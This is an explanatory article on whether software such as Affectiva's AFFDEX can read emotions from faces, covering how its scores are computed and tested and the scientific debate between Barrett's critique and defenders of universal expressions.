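# Can software read emotions from faces? The scientific criticism and Affectiva's replies

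## How Affectiva's software scores emotions, and how accurately

Affectiva, a Boston-area company, makes AFFDEX, software that takes video of a face and returns scores for labels such as joy, anger and engagement. Computer scientist Rana el Kaliouby and Rosalind Picard, who wrote the book *Affective Computing*, founded the company in 2009 as a spinout of the MIT Media Lab. Advertisers were early customers. MIT News reported in 2014 that Affectiva had recorded about 1,500 people's reactions to more than 200 advertisements for the food company Mars, and combined them with a survey to predict sales.

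Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver-monitoring systems, bought Affectiva in 2021. The software is still on sale in 2026, now through Smart Eye's subsidiary iMotions. Smart Eye's *Welcome to the World of Affectiva's Emotion Sensing AI* (2025) lists more than 20 facial expression classifiers, nine "emotional states" and measures of engagement, attention and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is). iMotions' *Affectiva SDK* lists an Android version and new scores for pain and yawning.

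In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues concluded that nobody can confidently infer a person's emotion from facial movements alone, and Affectiva has since answered its critics. To judge either side, readers need to know something about what Affectiva's software, AFFDEX, computes.

### Facial movements and the emotions assigned to them

Most software of this kind rests on basic-emotion theory, developed mainly by the psychologist Paul Ekman. As summarised by Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (2020), the theory holds that there are a few basic emotions, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. It also holds that each has its own innate and universal facial configuration, so the face shows what a person feels. Affectiva openly adopted this theory, citing Ekman's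 research in *The emotion behind facial expressions* as proof that the core expressions are "universally recognized and inherent".

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, is an inventory of visible facial movements and does not depend on that theory. Each movement is called an "action unit" (AU) and has a number. AU 4 is the lowering of the brow, and AU 12 is the pulling up of the lip corners. There are 33 to 44 action units, depending on the version, according to the handbook chapter *Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing* (2014), and Ekman and Friesen identified them by observing faces, recording the electrical activity of facial muscles and stimulating those muscles with current. A coder who writes down AU 12 records only that the lip corners went up, not whether the person was happy.

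EMFACS, a separate set of rules by Friesen and Ekman from 1983, links combinations of action units to emotions. Two coders who disagree about whether a brow was lowered (AU 4) can check the video again, but the video will not help them much in deciding whether a lowered brow with pressed lips meant anger, because that depends on whether the rule is true.

### From video to emotion score

AFFDEX works in the same two stages, first identifying movements and then emotions. McDuff, Mahmoud and colleagues (2016) described the original version in *AFFDEX SDK*. Bishay, Preston and colleagues (2022) described its successor in *AFFDEX 2.0*, for which Affectiva replaced the older image-analysis methods with neural networks.

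In version 2.0, a face detector searches the whole frame every half second, and a smaller network tracks the outer corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the chin from frame to frame. The program uses these four points to level the face, then scales it to 96 by 96 pixels. Two convolutional networks (neural networks that learn patterns in images) score each of 20 facial movements. To build them, Affectiva used about 55,000 videos of people in more than 90 countries watching advertisements, on which trained FACS coders had marked the action units. It trained the networks on 40,900 of the videos and kept the rest for tuning and testing. The program then smooths the scores over time, subtracts a baseline drawn from the preceding frames, and applies a soft threshold to keep false positives rare. An earlier version of the paper by Bishay and colleagues gives the target false-positive rate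 as 2%.

So far the output only describes the face. The next step turns it into emotions, and for the seven basic emotions (Affectiva adds contempt to the usual six) it involves no data about what anyone felt. Each emotion score is a normalised weighted sum of the movement scores. Affectiva's engineers deduced the weights from EMFACS and added negative weights for opposing movements, to cut down false positives. For anger the sum has this form:

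anger = w₄·AU4 + w₁₅·AU15 + w₂₄·AU24 − w₁·AU1 − w₂·AU2 − w₁₂·AU12

The anger score is a weighted sum of facial movements and doesn't take the person's situation into account. A lowered brow (AU 4), lowered lip corners (AU 15) and pressed lips (AU 24) raise the score, while raised inner and outer brows (AU 1 and 2) and a smile (AU 12) lower it. Bishay and colleagues give the signs of these weights but not their sizes. If each weight were one third in size, for example, a face with 80 for the lowered brow, 40 for the lip corners and 60 for the pressed lips would get an anger score of 60. Adding a smile of 45 would reduce the score to 45.

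The summary scores for engagement and valence work in much the same way. Affectiva's *Emotion AI 101* (2017) lists the movements used to calculate engagement, and iMotions' *AI-Driven Emotion Recognition 101*, a later copy of the same post, lists those used for valence.

| Score | Range | Movements that raise it | Movements that lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0 to 100 | Brow furrow, lip corner depressor, lip press | Inner and outer brow raise, smile |
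| Valence | −100 to 100 | Smile, cheek raise | Inner brow raise, brow furrow, nose wrinkle, lip corner depressor, chin raise, lip press |
| Engagement | 0 to 100 | Smile, cheek raise, inner and outer brow raise, brow furrow, nose wrinkle, lip corner depressor, chin raise, lip press, mouth open, lip suck | None listed |

Engagement therefore measures how much the face moves, and a viewer who sits absorbed and motionless will score low. Positive valence is essentially a measure of smiling. That leaves out a lot if *More than just smiling*, a 2026 paper, is right in finding that smiling is part of the characteristic expression of only eight of 22 positive emotions. The smile detector also doesn't distinguish between kinds of smile. Affectiva's researchers wrote in *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions* that it captures both Duchenne smiles, in which the cheeks also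 rise and which many psychologists associate with real enjoyment, and smiles without raised cheeks.

AFFDEX can count a furrowed brow toward more than one emotion. The movement raises the score for anger and lowers the score for valence, and it is also part of two of the six combinations of movements that trigger the score for confusion. El Kaliouby, talking to MIT News about viewers who furrow their brows at an advertisement, interpreted the expression as confusion. That may well be right for advertisements, but it relies on knowing what the person was watching.

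The meaning of a given score, such as 40, is also not entirely clear. Affectiva says the number rises as an expression "occurs and intensifies", but also describes it as a degree of confidence, which is a different thing. Researchers who use the product have interpreted it both ways. *Facial Regulation During Dyadic Interaction* treats the movement scores as intensities. *Eye gaze and facial displays of emotion during emotional film clips* interprets an emotion score of 10, the default cut-off in iMotions' software, as a 10% likelihood that a human rater would give the face that label. Under either interpretation, the score is not the probability that the person feels the emotion.

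### Agreement with human coders

People who call such software accurate can mean that it detects the same facial movements as trained coders, that it gives posed photographs the same emotion labels they already have, or that its emotion scores match what people feel. Good results on one of these are weak evidence about the others.

Affectiva's own figures mostly measure how well its software agrees with coders. In 2017 Affectiva reported an area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve above 0.9 for movements such as smiles and brow furrows, and above 0.8 for subtler ones such as the lip corner depressor and the inner brow raise. A smile detector gives every frame a score, and the user picks a cut-off above which a frame counts as a smile. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the smiles that coders marked but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of smiles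 caught against the share of other frames wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen frame with a smile gets a higher score than a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The share of detections that are right depends heavily on how rare the movement is, so a value of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of them are right. If a movement is present in 1% of frames, a detector that catches half of the cases with a 2% false-positive rate will produce 50 correct detections and 198 false ones in 10,000 frames.

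On 8,200 test videos, Bishay and colleagues measured an average area of 0.88 for AFFDEX 2.0 across the 20 movements, compared with 0.84 for the original. The new version scored 0.97 for the lip corner puller but only 0.71 for the jaw drop. The original scored 0.76 for the inner brow raise and 0.78 for the lip corner depressor, slightly below the figures Affectiva published in 2017, though the test material had changed. The new version narrowed some gaps between groups of people. For faces that Affectiva classed as African, the average rose from 0.77 to 0.86. It still did worse on older people, averaging 0.71 for those aged 65 and over, compared with 0.89 for those aged 18 to 24.

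The most recent large test, *Benchmarking Facial Action Coding at Scale* (Bishay, 2026), comes from the seller. It compared AFFDEX 2.0 with two free toolkits on 7,805 videos and 13 facial movements. AFFDEX averaged 0.907, OpenFace 0.721 and LibreFace 0.677. The lead is large, but Affectiva had collected these videos by the same method as its training data, from people watching advertisements, which gave AFFDEX an advantage. With a cut-off of 50, AFFDEX's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of movements caught and the share of other frames correctly left unmarked) was 0.753. If the false-positive rate is still near 2%, the detectors missed almost half of the movements that the coders had marked.

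Other teams have checked AFFDEX against electromyography, which records facial muscle activity through electrodes on the skin. *Measuring facial mimicry* (2024) found that AFFDEX tracked the slight smiles of people watching a joyful face, with a lag of about 800 milliseconds. The electrodes also picked up a brow-lowering response, but AFFDEX recorded only random fluctuation for that movement. AFFDEX detects smiles best in nearly every test, which also makes joy its most dependable label.

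### Agreement with emotion labels

Stöckli and colleagues published a detailed independent test of the emotion scores in 2018, using a version of AFFDEX that predates the neural networks of 2.0. They compared it with FACET, a rival program that iMotions sold until Apple bought FACET's maker. They used 600 photographs from three research databases, all of white models posing basic emotions, most of them guided by FACS experts. They counted a classification as correct if the highest emotion score matched the photograph's label.

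AFFDEX matched 73% of the labels and FACET matched 97%. AFFDEX made few mistakes on happy faces, but it often mistook anger for sadness and usually mistook fear for surprise. In two of the three databases, it labeled no fearful faces correctly. Fear and surprise share raised brows and raised upper eyelids, so weighted sums over the same movements will easily confuse them. On two of the databases, human judges had scored about 85%, compared with 70% for AFFDEX.

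These were close to ideal conditions, since the models had posed the configurations that the software looks for. Stöckli and colleagues also asked 110 students to imitate such photographs in front of a webcam. AFFDEX matched 55% of the students' expressions and FACET 63%. AFFDEX matched 91% of the happy expressions but 1% of the fearful ones. Nobody checked how well the students had imitated the photographs, and most people are probably bad at posing fear on request, so the students were partly responsible for that low score.

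Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial products, including an older version of AFFDEX, on 937 short videos. About half the videos showed posed expressions, and the rest showed students reacting to film clips. The products matched between 48% and 62% of the labels, and human observers did better. All the products did worse on the spontaneous expressions. The people who built the database labeled those videos by eye, so even this part of the test measures how well the software agrees with onlookers.

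There is less evidence for AFFDEX 2.0. Bishay and colleagues tested its emotion scores on AffWild2, a public collection of unposed videos with emotion labels, and report an F1 score of 0.36. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found, and its maximum is 1. The researchers call this the best result among published methods, by 0.001 over the next best. They also left out all conversational videos and every face with a label outside the basic emotions, which makes the ranking hard to trust. The low score seems more informative than the ranking, since even the leading systems matched human labels poorly on everyday faces.

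### Agreement with felt emotion

Stöckli and colleagues came closer to testing whether the software detects feelings when they showed the same 110 students six pictures chosen to be pleasant or unpleasant, including puppies, a landscape, a hurt dog and a cow bleeding to death. They checked only whether the software got the valence right. A response counted as positive if happiness had the highest score and as negative if anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness did.

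AFFDEX classified 57% of the responses correctly (the paper also gives the figure as 55%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. It was right for 97% of the responses to unpleasant pictures but only 17% of the responses to pleasant ones, meaning it labelled nearly everything negative. Stöckli and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly due to the scoring rule. Five labels count as negative and one as positive, so when a face barely moves, random noise will usually give a negative label the highest score. Under the same rule, FACET was right for 63% of the responses to pleasant pictures and 71% of the responses to unpleasant ones.

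The result does not show where the failure occurred. For a correct answer, the picture had to produce the feeling, the feeling had to produce a facial configuration, and the software had to classify that configuration correctly. The researchers did not ask the students how they felt, and no coder examined their faces. A student who enjoyed the landscape without smiling therefore counts as an error by AFFDEX, as does a student who did not enjoy it. Magdin, Benko and Koprda (2019), in *A Case Study of Facial Emotion Classification Using Affdex*, had the same problem when they compared 50 students' reactions to 100 images with the reactions the researchers expected. They concluded that such systems detect only what shows on the face.

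Researchers still cite these old results to support using the new software. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, a 2025 study that used AFFDEX 2.0, cites the 2018 figures to justify its choice of software. It describes the 73% as accuracy for valence, but that figure was accuracy for emotion labels on posed photographs.

Affectiva went beyond EMFACS for two of its scores, sentimentality and confusion. For sentimentality, its staff picked 15 sentimental advertisements and 15 others, then searched videos of 4,650 viewers for combinations of facial movements that were more common during the sentimental ones. On a scale where chance is 50, the resulting score reached 79 at separating the two groups of advertisements, which is fairly good, and 60 at picking out the sentimental moments within an advertisement. Because the labels describe the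 advertisements, a viewer who was bored by a sentimental one still counts as an example of sentimentality in the data.

A direct test has to ask people what they felt. *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects* did this with video commercials and found that automatic measurements of smiling and cheek raising predicted how much joy viewers reported, though reported joy was highest at moderate average levels of smiling. Küster, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research*, describe the general link between expression and feeling as moderate at best and sometimes absent. They still see a use for the software in market research, because it can help forecast what people will buy whether a smile came from pleasure or politeness.

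## Barrett and colleagues' case against inferring emotions from faces

AFFDEX can measure felt emotion only if people's faces show it. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) reviewed the research on whether they do. Barrett, of Northeastern University, wrote it with Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology; Stacy Marsella, a computer scientist at Northeastern and the University of Glasgow; Aleix Martinez, a computer vision researcher at Ohio State University; and Seth Pollak, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studies children. According to Northeastern, they spent two years going through hundreds of experiments.

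Barrett and colleagues set out to test the "common view" that each of the six usual basic emotions has a facial configuration dependable enough to diagnose it. They found this assumption in preschool posters, emojis, psychiatric tests, courtrooms, the training of American airport security staff and the technology industry. They name Affectiva and Microsoft among the companies that claim to read emotions automatically, but they did not test either company's emotion labels. Their argument concerns the assumption behind such labels, so it would apply even to a program that detected every facial movement perfectly.

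Barrett and colleagues write that their article is "not a referendum" on Ekman's basic-emotion theory. Basic-emotion theorists accept that anger looks somewhat different from one occasion to the next. They expect variation around a prototypical face and attribute larger departures to outside influences, such as social rules about what to show. The common view is cruder, and Barrett and colleagues blame scientists, including themselves, for spreading it. Two of them, Adolphs and Pollak, had run experiments that used only posed, stereotyped photographs. But Barrett and colleagues later conclude that faces vary too much for basic-emotion theory to explain and that there appear to be no prototypical expressions, which contradicts the theory. Barrett is also the author of a rival theory, the theory of constructed emotion.

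### Reverse inference and the four criteria

Someone who sees a smile and concludes that the person is happy is making a reverse inference, reasoning from an expression back to its supposed cause. The observer is estimating p(happiness | smile), the probability of happiness given a smile. Most experiments on facial movement measure the opposite, p(smile | happiness), and one can be high when the other is low. For example, nearly everyone with measles has a fever, but few people with a fever have measles. AFFDEX makes a reverse inference whenever it turns a lowered brow and pressed lips into an anger score.

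Barrett and colleagues set four criteria for a sound reverse inference. For scowls and anger they come to this:

- Reliability: people scowl when they are angry, and do so more often than chance would produce.
- Specificity: people rarely scowl when they are not angry, for instance when they are sad, confused or suffering from indigestion.
- Generalizability: the same pattern turns up in different studies and different populations, including infants, people blind from birth and people in small, remote societies.
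- Validity: independent evidence confirms that the person who scowls really is angry.

Barrett and colleagues adapted their cut-offs from a 1999 paper by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. Reliability or specificity of 70% to 90% counts as strong support for the common view, 40% to 69% as moderate, 20% to 39% as weak, and anything lower as none. Haidt and Keltner were writing about how people judge emotions in faces, and Barrett and colleagues assume that the same bands suit studies of how people move their faces. The bands are conventions, and they are rather generous for specificity.

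### How often the expected face appears

In a typical experiment, researchers show volunteers something meant to provoke an emotion, such as a photograph or film clip, and record their faces. They usually ask the volunteers what they felt. Coders then note the facial movements, and the researchers work out how often people who felt, for example, disgust made the expected face.

Barrett and colleagues relied mainly on a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by the Spanish psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols. The expanded version covered 131 effect sizes from 76 studies, with 4,487 participants. The expected facial configuration appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% across individual emotions. Its intensity correlated with the measure of emotion at .31 on average, with a range of .06 to .45. Both averages fall in the weak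 band.

Durán and Fernández-Dols later published a final version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), with somewhat different figures. The average was 13% when they counted only full configurations coded with FACS, and 23% when they included partial ones. The average correlation was .30. The results were strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and they varied from sample to sample. The 23% is probably the fairer figure for AFFDEX, since a lowered brow alone is enough to raise its anger score.

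The psychologists Witkower, Rule and Tracy interpret the same numbers differently in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They point out that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and that 76% of the pooled effects from earlier research on personality and social behaviour were weaker. They argue that it would have been larger still if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included in their main analyses both studies that compare the same person across episodes and studies of amusement, which might have counted as happiness.

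The complaint about exclusions is relevant to Affectiva, because following one viewer's face through an advertisement is more like a within-person study than a comparison of strangers. The point about size seems less helpful to the company. A correlation of .30 means that differences in one measure account for 9% of the differences in the other. Witkower and colleagues are right that faces and feelings are connected, and a correlation of that size is respectable evidence for the connection, but it gives little basis for judging what someone feels from a single face.

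Laboratory emotions may be too mild to move the face, so studies of people with a real reason to be happy are useful. Barrett and colleagues cite two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. The expected face was a Duchenne smile, with raised cheeks (AU 6) as well as raised lip corners (AU 12). Only 8 of the 55 winners in one study (15%) and 25 of the 119 in the other (21%) smiled this way. The eight who did so in the smaller study were all in a social interaction at the time. Whether fighters were interacting with an audience predicted their smiles better than how happy they reported being.

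The fighters had just finished a bout, and exhaustion may have kept some faces still. The audience's effect is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that people smile partly for others to see. Some field studies have found the expected expressions, but Barrett and colleagues say that such findings generally do not replicate.

People come closer to the expected faces when researchers ask them to pose them. Students in Canada and Gabon, and in a separate study students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States, posed the faces they believed they make for various emotions. Their poses matched the expected faces moderately to strongly for anger, fear and surprise, but only weakly for disgust and sadness. Barrett and colleagues take the gap between posed and spontaneous faces as a sign that poses may reflect stereotypes. If so, AFFDEX's 73% match with the labels on posed photographs shows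 mainly that it recognises the stereotypes.

The evidence is scarcer or weaker outside the usual samples of adults. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in a small, remote society. Studies of people blind from birth gave weak support for reliability at best, and studies of infants and toddlers gave none.

### The missing false-positive rates

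A reverse inference also depends on how often people make the same face without feeling the emotion, and Barrett and colleagues found very little data on this. Most studies in the meta-analysis did not report a false-positive rate, and the review's summary of studies of adults' facial movements lists specificity as "unknown" in every row. False positives are known to occur with the Duchenne smile, which people can produce on purpose when they are not happy, often to signal submission or friendliness.

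Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning one conditional probability into the other, shows how much the missing number matters:

p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) ÷ [p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) + p(scowl | no anger) × p(no anger)]

Suppose that people scowl in 22% of their angry moments, that they are angry in 10% of all moments, and that they scowl in 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 moments, 100 are angry and 22 of those include a scowl. The other 900 moments include 45 scowls. That makes 67 scowls, of which 22 (33%) mean anger. Only the 22% comes from research, and it is an average over several emotions, not a figure for anger. The other inputs are assumptions. Changing just the false-positive rate gives these results:

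| Non-angry moments with a scowl (assumed) | Scowls in 100 angry moments | Scowls in 900 other moments | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22 | 18 | 55% |
| 5% | 22 | 45 | 33% |
| 10% | 22 | 90 | 20% |

All three false-positive rates look plausible for everyday life, but a scowl would usually indicate anger at the lowest rate and usually not at the highest. A false-positive rate of 10% means a specificity of 90%, the top of the band that Barrett and colleagues call strong, yet four out of five scowls in this example would still mislead. The frequency of anger matters just as much. If people were angry in half of an experiment's moments, a scowl with a 5% false-positive rate would correctly indicate anger 81% of the time, so a test with equal numbers of angry and calm faces can make a reverse inference look much safer than it is.

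Barrett's group later got closer to measuring the missing number. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) used 604 portraits of 155 actors by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given each actor detailed scenes to play, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his Harley. A group of 839 online volunteers rated the written scenes for 13 emotions, and three FACS coders marked the movements in the faces. The researchers used human coders because automatic programs (they cite Affectiva's among others) systematically miscoded certain action units.

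The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger portrayals, and about half of their scowls came in scenes about something else. A scowl was still informative, because anger was the main emotion in only 128 of the 604 scenes (21%). Seeing a scowl therefore raised the chance of anger from about one in five to about one in two. If these figures are right, the actors scowled in roughly 8% of the other scenes. If they scowled at the same rates but anger were the main emotion in only 10% of scenes, 29% of their scowls would come in anger scenes.

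Fear, happiness and surprise did better, with moderate reliability and specificity. The expected faces were no more common in more intense scenes, but they were less specific. Across nine emotions, the average share of expected faces that belonged to some other emotion rose from 58% to 77%. Le Mau and colleagues suggest that intense scenes may evoke several emotions at once. When other volunteers judged the faces alongside the scenes, their ratings correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenes alone (median .84) than with ratings of the faces alone (.66). The scene outweighed the face for every emotion except anger.

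Because the actors were performing, this evidence should count for less than evidence about people's actual feelings. The pictures are also stills, the actors worked in North America, and a good actor may avoid an expression because it is obvious. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* quotes Barrett as saying that the scenes contained no emotion words, but according to the paper, some did. Those words probably didn't bias the results in Barrett's favour, since a word like "angry" should have pushed actors towards the stereotyped face.

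### The problem of measuring felt emotion

To calculate how often angry people scowl, researchers have to know who is angry, but Barrett and colleagues report that no bodily or neural measure reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. When people are angry, the electrical conductance of their skin may rise, fall or stay the same. Individual studies often find a pattern of brain activity for anger or fear, but the pattern differs from one study to the next.

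Researchers therefore rely on human judgment. They ask volunteers what they feel, ask onlookers to judge, or assume that a stimulus produced the intended emotion. Volunteers may not notice an emotion or may lack words for it, and assumptions can be wrong. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away, and interpreted the babies' scowls as anger. Years later, members of the same research programme concluded that such faces go with unpleasantness and distress in general. To test whether a scowl reveals anger, a scientist must first infer anger from something else, which is also a reverse inference. Barrett and colleagues say this is why studies almost never address validity.

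The difficulty makes the critics' numbers less reliable, as well as their opponents'. Random error in two measures makes the correlation between them look smaller than it is. If error made up 30% of the variation in both the emotion ratings and the facial measurements (an assumed figure), an observed correlation of .30 would correspond to a true one of about .43. That would move the link from weak to moderate on the scale Barrett and colleagues use. Laboratory stimuli may also evoke weak or mixed emotions. A volunteer who is slightly irritated by a film clip may tick "anger" on a form but have no reason to scowl. The evidence from judo winners suggests that mild stimuli are not the whole explanation, but happiness after a match differs from fury at a person, which researchers can hardly provoke at full strength in a laboratory.

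Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, and that faces convey a lot of social information. But they deny that anyone can confidently infer anger from a scowl alone. They leave open the possibility that facial movements could reliably indicate emotions if researchers measured them together with the situation, the rest of the body and the person's history.

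Barrett and colleagues advise people to describe a facial configuration by its appearance, saying "scowl" rather than "expression of anger", until it meets all four criteria. They also prefer "infer" to "recognize" when an observer names an emotion, and "agreement" to "accuracy" when two observers name the same one. Some of AFFDEX's labels, such as "brow furrow" and "lip press", describe the face as they advise, but "anger" names an emotion. Barrett told Northeastern University that companies using labels like "anger" can probably pick out a scowl under good conditions, but that the person scowling may not be angry.

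## The defence of universal expressions, and the answers to it

Most emotion researchers think that some facial expressions are universal. *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, by Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, cites a 2014 survey in which a large majority agreed that people everywhere recognise certain emotions from certain faces. The paper's own fieldwork challenges that view. The evidence for universality is stronger than the low averages in the 2019 review might suggest, but much of it concerns the names observers give to faces, not what the people making the faces feel.

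### Evolved signals, New Guinea and display rules

Charles Darwin argued in 1872 that humans share a set of inherited expressions. Ekman (1999), in *Facial expressions*, recounts that Darwin sent 16 questions to Englishmen in eight parts of the world, who reported seeing the expressions they knew from home. Later theorists proposed functions for the movements, such as widening the eyes to see more of a threat or wrinkling the nose to keep out foul air. Some expressions may be older than humans. *Revisiting Darwin's comparisons between human and non-human primate facial signals* (2022) reports that the scream face of chimpanzees shares five of the eight action units in the human one, and that both species scream at threats and other causes of distress. This is decent evidence that the movement is inherited, but the distress could be fear, pain or anger.

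In the 1960s the psychologist Silvan Tomkins advised both Ekman and Carroll Izard on similar experiments without telling either about the other. According to Ekman (1993), both found high agreement across literate cultures about which emotion word fits which face, and Izard found that most of this agreement remained when people chose their own words. But the participants might have learned the expressions from films and magazines, so Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen tested people in New Guinea and Borneo who could not read. They reported in 1969 that these people also chose the predicted emotions, though less consistently than literate groups.

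Ekman and Friesen followed this with a larger study of the Fore people of New Guinea, published in 1971. They told each participant a story, showed three photographs and asked which face fitted. In the story for fear, reprinted in Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a wild pig stands in the doorway of a house that has no knife, axe or bow in it. The review *Universality Reconsidered* (Gendron, 2018) lists 189 adults and 130 children for this study, and 34 adults for Ekman's 1972 study of the Dani, also of New Guinea. Agreement in these early matching tasks was moderate to strong.

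Ekman's theory that expressions are universal has to explain why faces vary so much. He attributed the variation to display rules, which the Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions* defines as learned rules about when, how and to whom people may show an emotion. Ekman and Friesen compared Japanese and American participants and found that the two groups showed the same expressions in private but differed in public.

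Display rules explain why an angry employee might keep a straight face in front of the boss, or why someone unhappy might smile at a guest, but not why a person alone with a crossword would scowl. They also imply that faces match feelings best when nobody is watching, whereas the judo winners in the 2019 review smiled mostly when they were dealing with other people.

In February 2014 Barrett criticised the universality research in *The New York Times*. Ekman and Keltner, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, replied publicly. They said that researchers had replicated the labelling results nearly 200 times, and cited a study by Haidt and Keltner in which people in rural India and the United States largely agreed even when they described faces in their own words. They suggested that Barrett's contrary evidence came from faces outside the set that Darwin and Tomkins had selected.

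Ekman and Keltner also accused Barrett of ignoring more than 100 studies of spontaneous expressions, and others in which posing an expression changed people's bodily and brain activity. These studies are more relevant because they don't depend on observers' labels. But their number is little evidence of how strong the link between expression and emotion is, and the meta-analysis behind the 2019 review found it weak on average. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, agree with the 2019 review that anger as a whole has no distinctive bodily pattern, but report that studies have found patterns for narrower kinds of anger, such as anger in self-defence.

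In a 2015 exchange with two critics, Keltner and Daniel Cordaro maintained that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise have distinct facial movements, but conceded that these movements vary with the person and the context and are "only weakly associated with the experience of emotion" (Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, 2015, in *Debate*). They put the usual correlations at .25 to .40, close to what the meta-analysis later found. They also said that the full expressions are less common than theorists had assumed, but noted that laboratories rarely provoke real fear or rage.

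### Choosing from a list and free labelling

Most of the recognition studies also have a problem: they asked participants to choose from a short list of words or faces, so participants could not give any other answer. For example, someone who thought a scowling man had indigestion could not say so if the options were six emotions. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) cites a meta-analysis in which 95% of the studies used this format. Participants from Western countries picked the expected answer about 85% of the time, and those from less similar cultures about 72%.

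A list of words also makes partial knowledge look like full recognition. A participant who can tell only that a face looks unpleasant and agitated can narrow the six usual words to angry, afraid and disgusted. A guess will then be right one time in three, twice the rate expected from chance. Participants can also eliminate words they have already used, or learn the right answers during the experiment. American children learned to call an invented puffed-cheek face "pax" about as consistently as they labelled the supposedly universal expressions. This shows that such tasks can teach people the answers, but not that the Fore learned them that way.

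Other doubts are specific to the New Guinea research. Sorenson, who was on Ekman's expedition, later warned that conversations between translators and participants might have steered the answers. The fear story reprinted by Penn State repeatedly describes the person as afraid, so a participant could match the word without working out the emotion from the scene.

Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, including Barrett, showed six posed faces to each of 43 Hadza adults in northern Tanzania and 45 American adults in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020). They used free labelling, asking participants to describe each face in their own words.

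| Face shown | Expected emotion | Hadza who named it | Americans who named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | Anger | 65% | 69% |
| Smile | Happiness | 44% | 78% |
| Wide eyes | Surprise | 15% | 76% |
| Pout | Sadness | 12% | 76% |
| Wide-eyed gasp | Fear | 7% | 67% |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | 0% | 69% |

The Hadza almost matched the Americans on scowls, but 11 of them also used their word for anger for the pout, nine for the gasp and seven for the wrinkled nose. Across all six faces, the scowl accounted for only about 46% of the Hadza's uses of the word, compared with about 97% of the Americans'. Vocabulary may be part of the reason, since Gendron and colleagues found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadza dictionary. Many Hadza participants described actions instead, with 58% saying that the smiling person was laughing or smiling and 42% that the pouting person was crying. A defender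 of Ekman could reasonably count "crying" as close to sadness, although some of the Hadza also said that the person with the wrinkled nose was crying.

The American results also show that lists cannot be responsible for all the agreement in Western samples. With no list, the Americans gave the expected word 73% of the time, while the Hadza averaged 24%.

In a second experiment, the researchers told Hadza participants a short story and asked them to choose between two faces. On average, the Hadza chose the expected face more often than chance, even when the two faces were equally unpleasant and equally agitated. But only 28 of 48 participants beat chance on those trials, compared with 43 of 48 when one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant. The participants seem to have relied largely on whether a face looked pleasant or unpleasant, and perhaps also on some knowledge of specific emotions.

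Lists do not always produce high agreement. Crivelli and the anthropologist Sergio Jarillo learned the local language in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, then showed 68 children and adolescents six photographs and asked them to point to the person who felt a given emotion. Crivelli and colleagues report that 58% chose the smile for happiness, and between 7% and 46% chose the expected face for each of the other emotions. Spanish children scored between 83% and 100% on the same task. On Matemo Island in Mozambique, 36 young people chose the smile 56% of the time and the other expected faces 22% to 53% of the time.

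Many Trobrianders also associated the standard expression of fear, a gasping face, with anger or threat. *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (Crivelli, Russell and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of 72 other adolescents, half of them asked about emotions and half about social motives. In the emotion group, 56% matched the gasping face to anger, and only 6% matched the scowl to it. In the other group, 69% matched the gasp to threat. The researchers then asked 58 more Trobrianders which face belonged to someone about to attack, and 78% chose the gasp. Spanish adolescents most often chose the scowl (47%). The gasping face includes raised brows, which AFFDEX counts against anger, so the software would tend to miss anger in the face that most of these Trobrianders associate with it. Matching tasks can't show whether angry Trobrianders actually make that face.

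Defenders of universality have replied to these findings. The psychologist Jessica Tracy, quoted in Suttie (2017), says the sheer number of supportive studies shows something universal. Tracy and a colleague had tested 39 adults in Burkina Faso, who chose the expected label 47.5% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. Another psychologist, Disa Sauter, worried that Crivelli's results may not be consistent. Her worry has some basis, since the share of Trobrianders who matched smiles to happiness was 58% in one study and 100% in the other.

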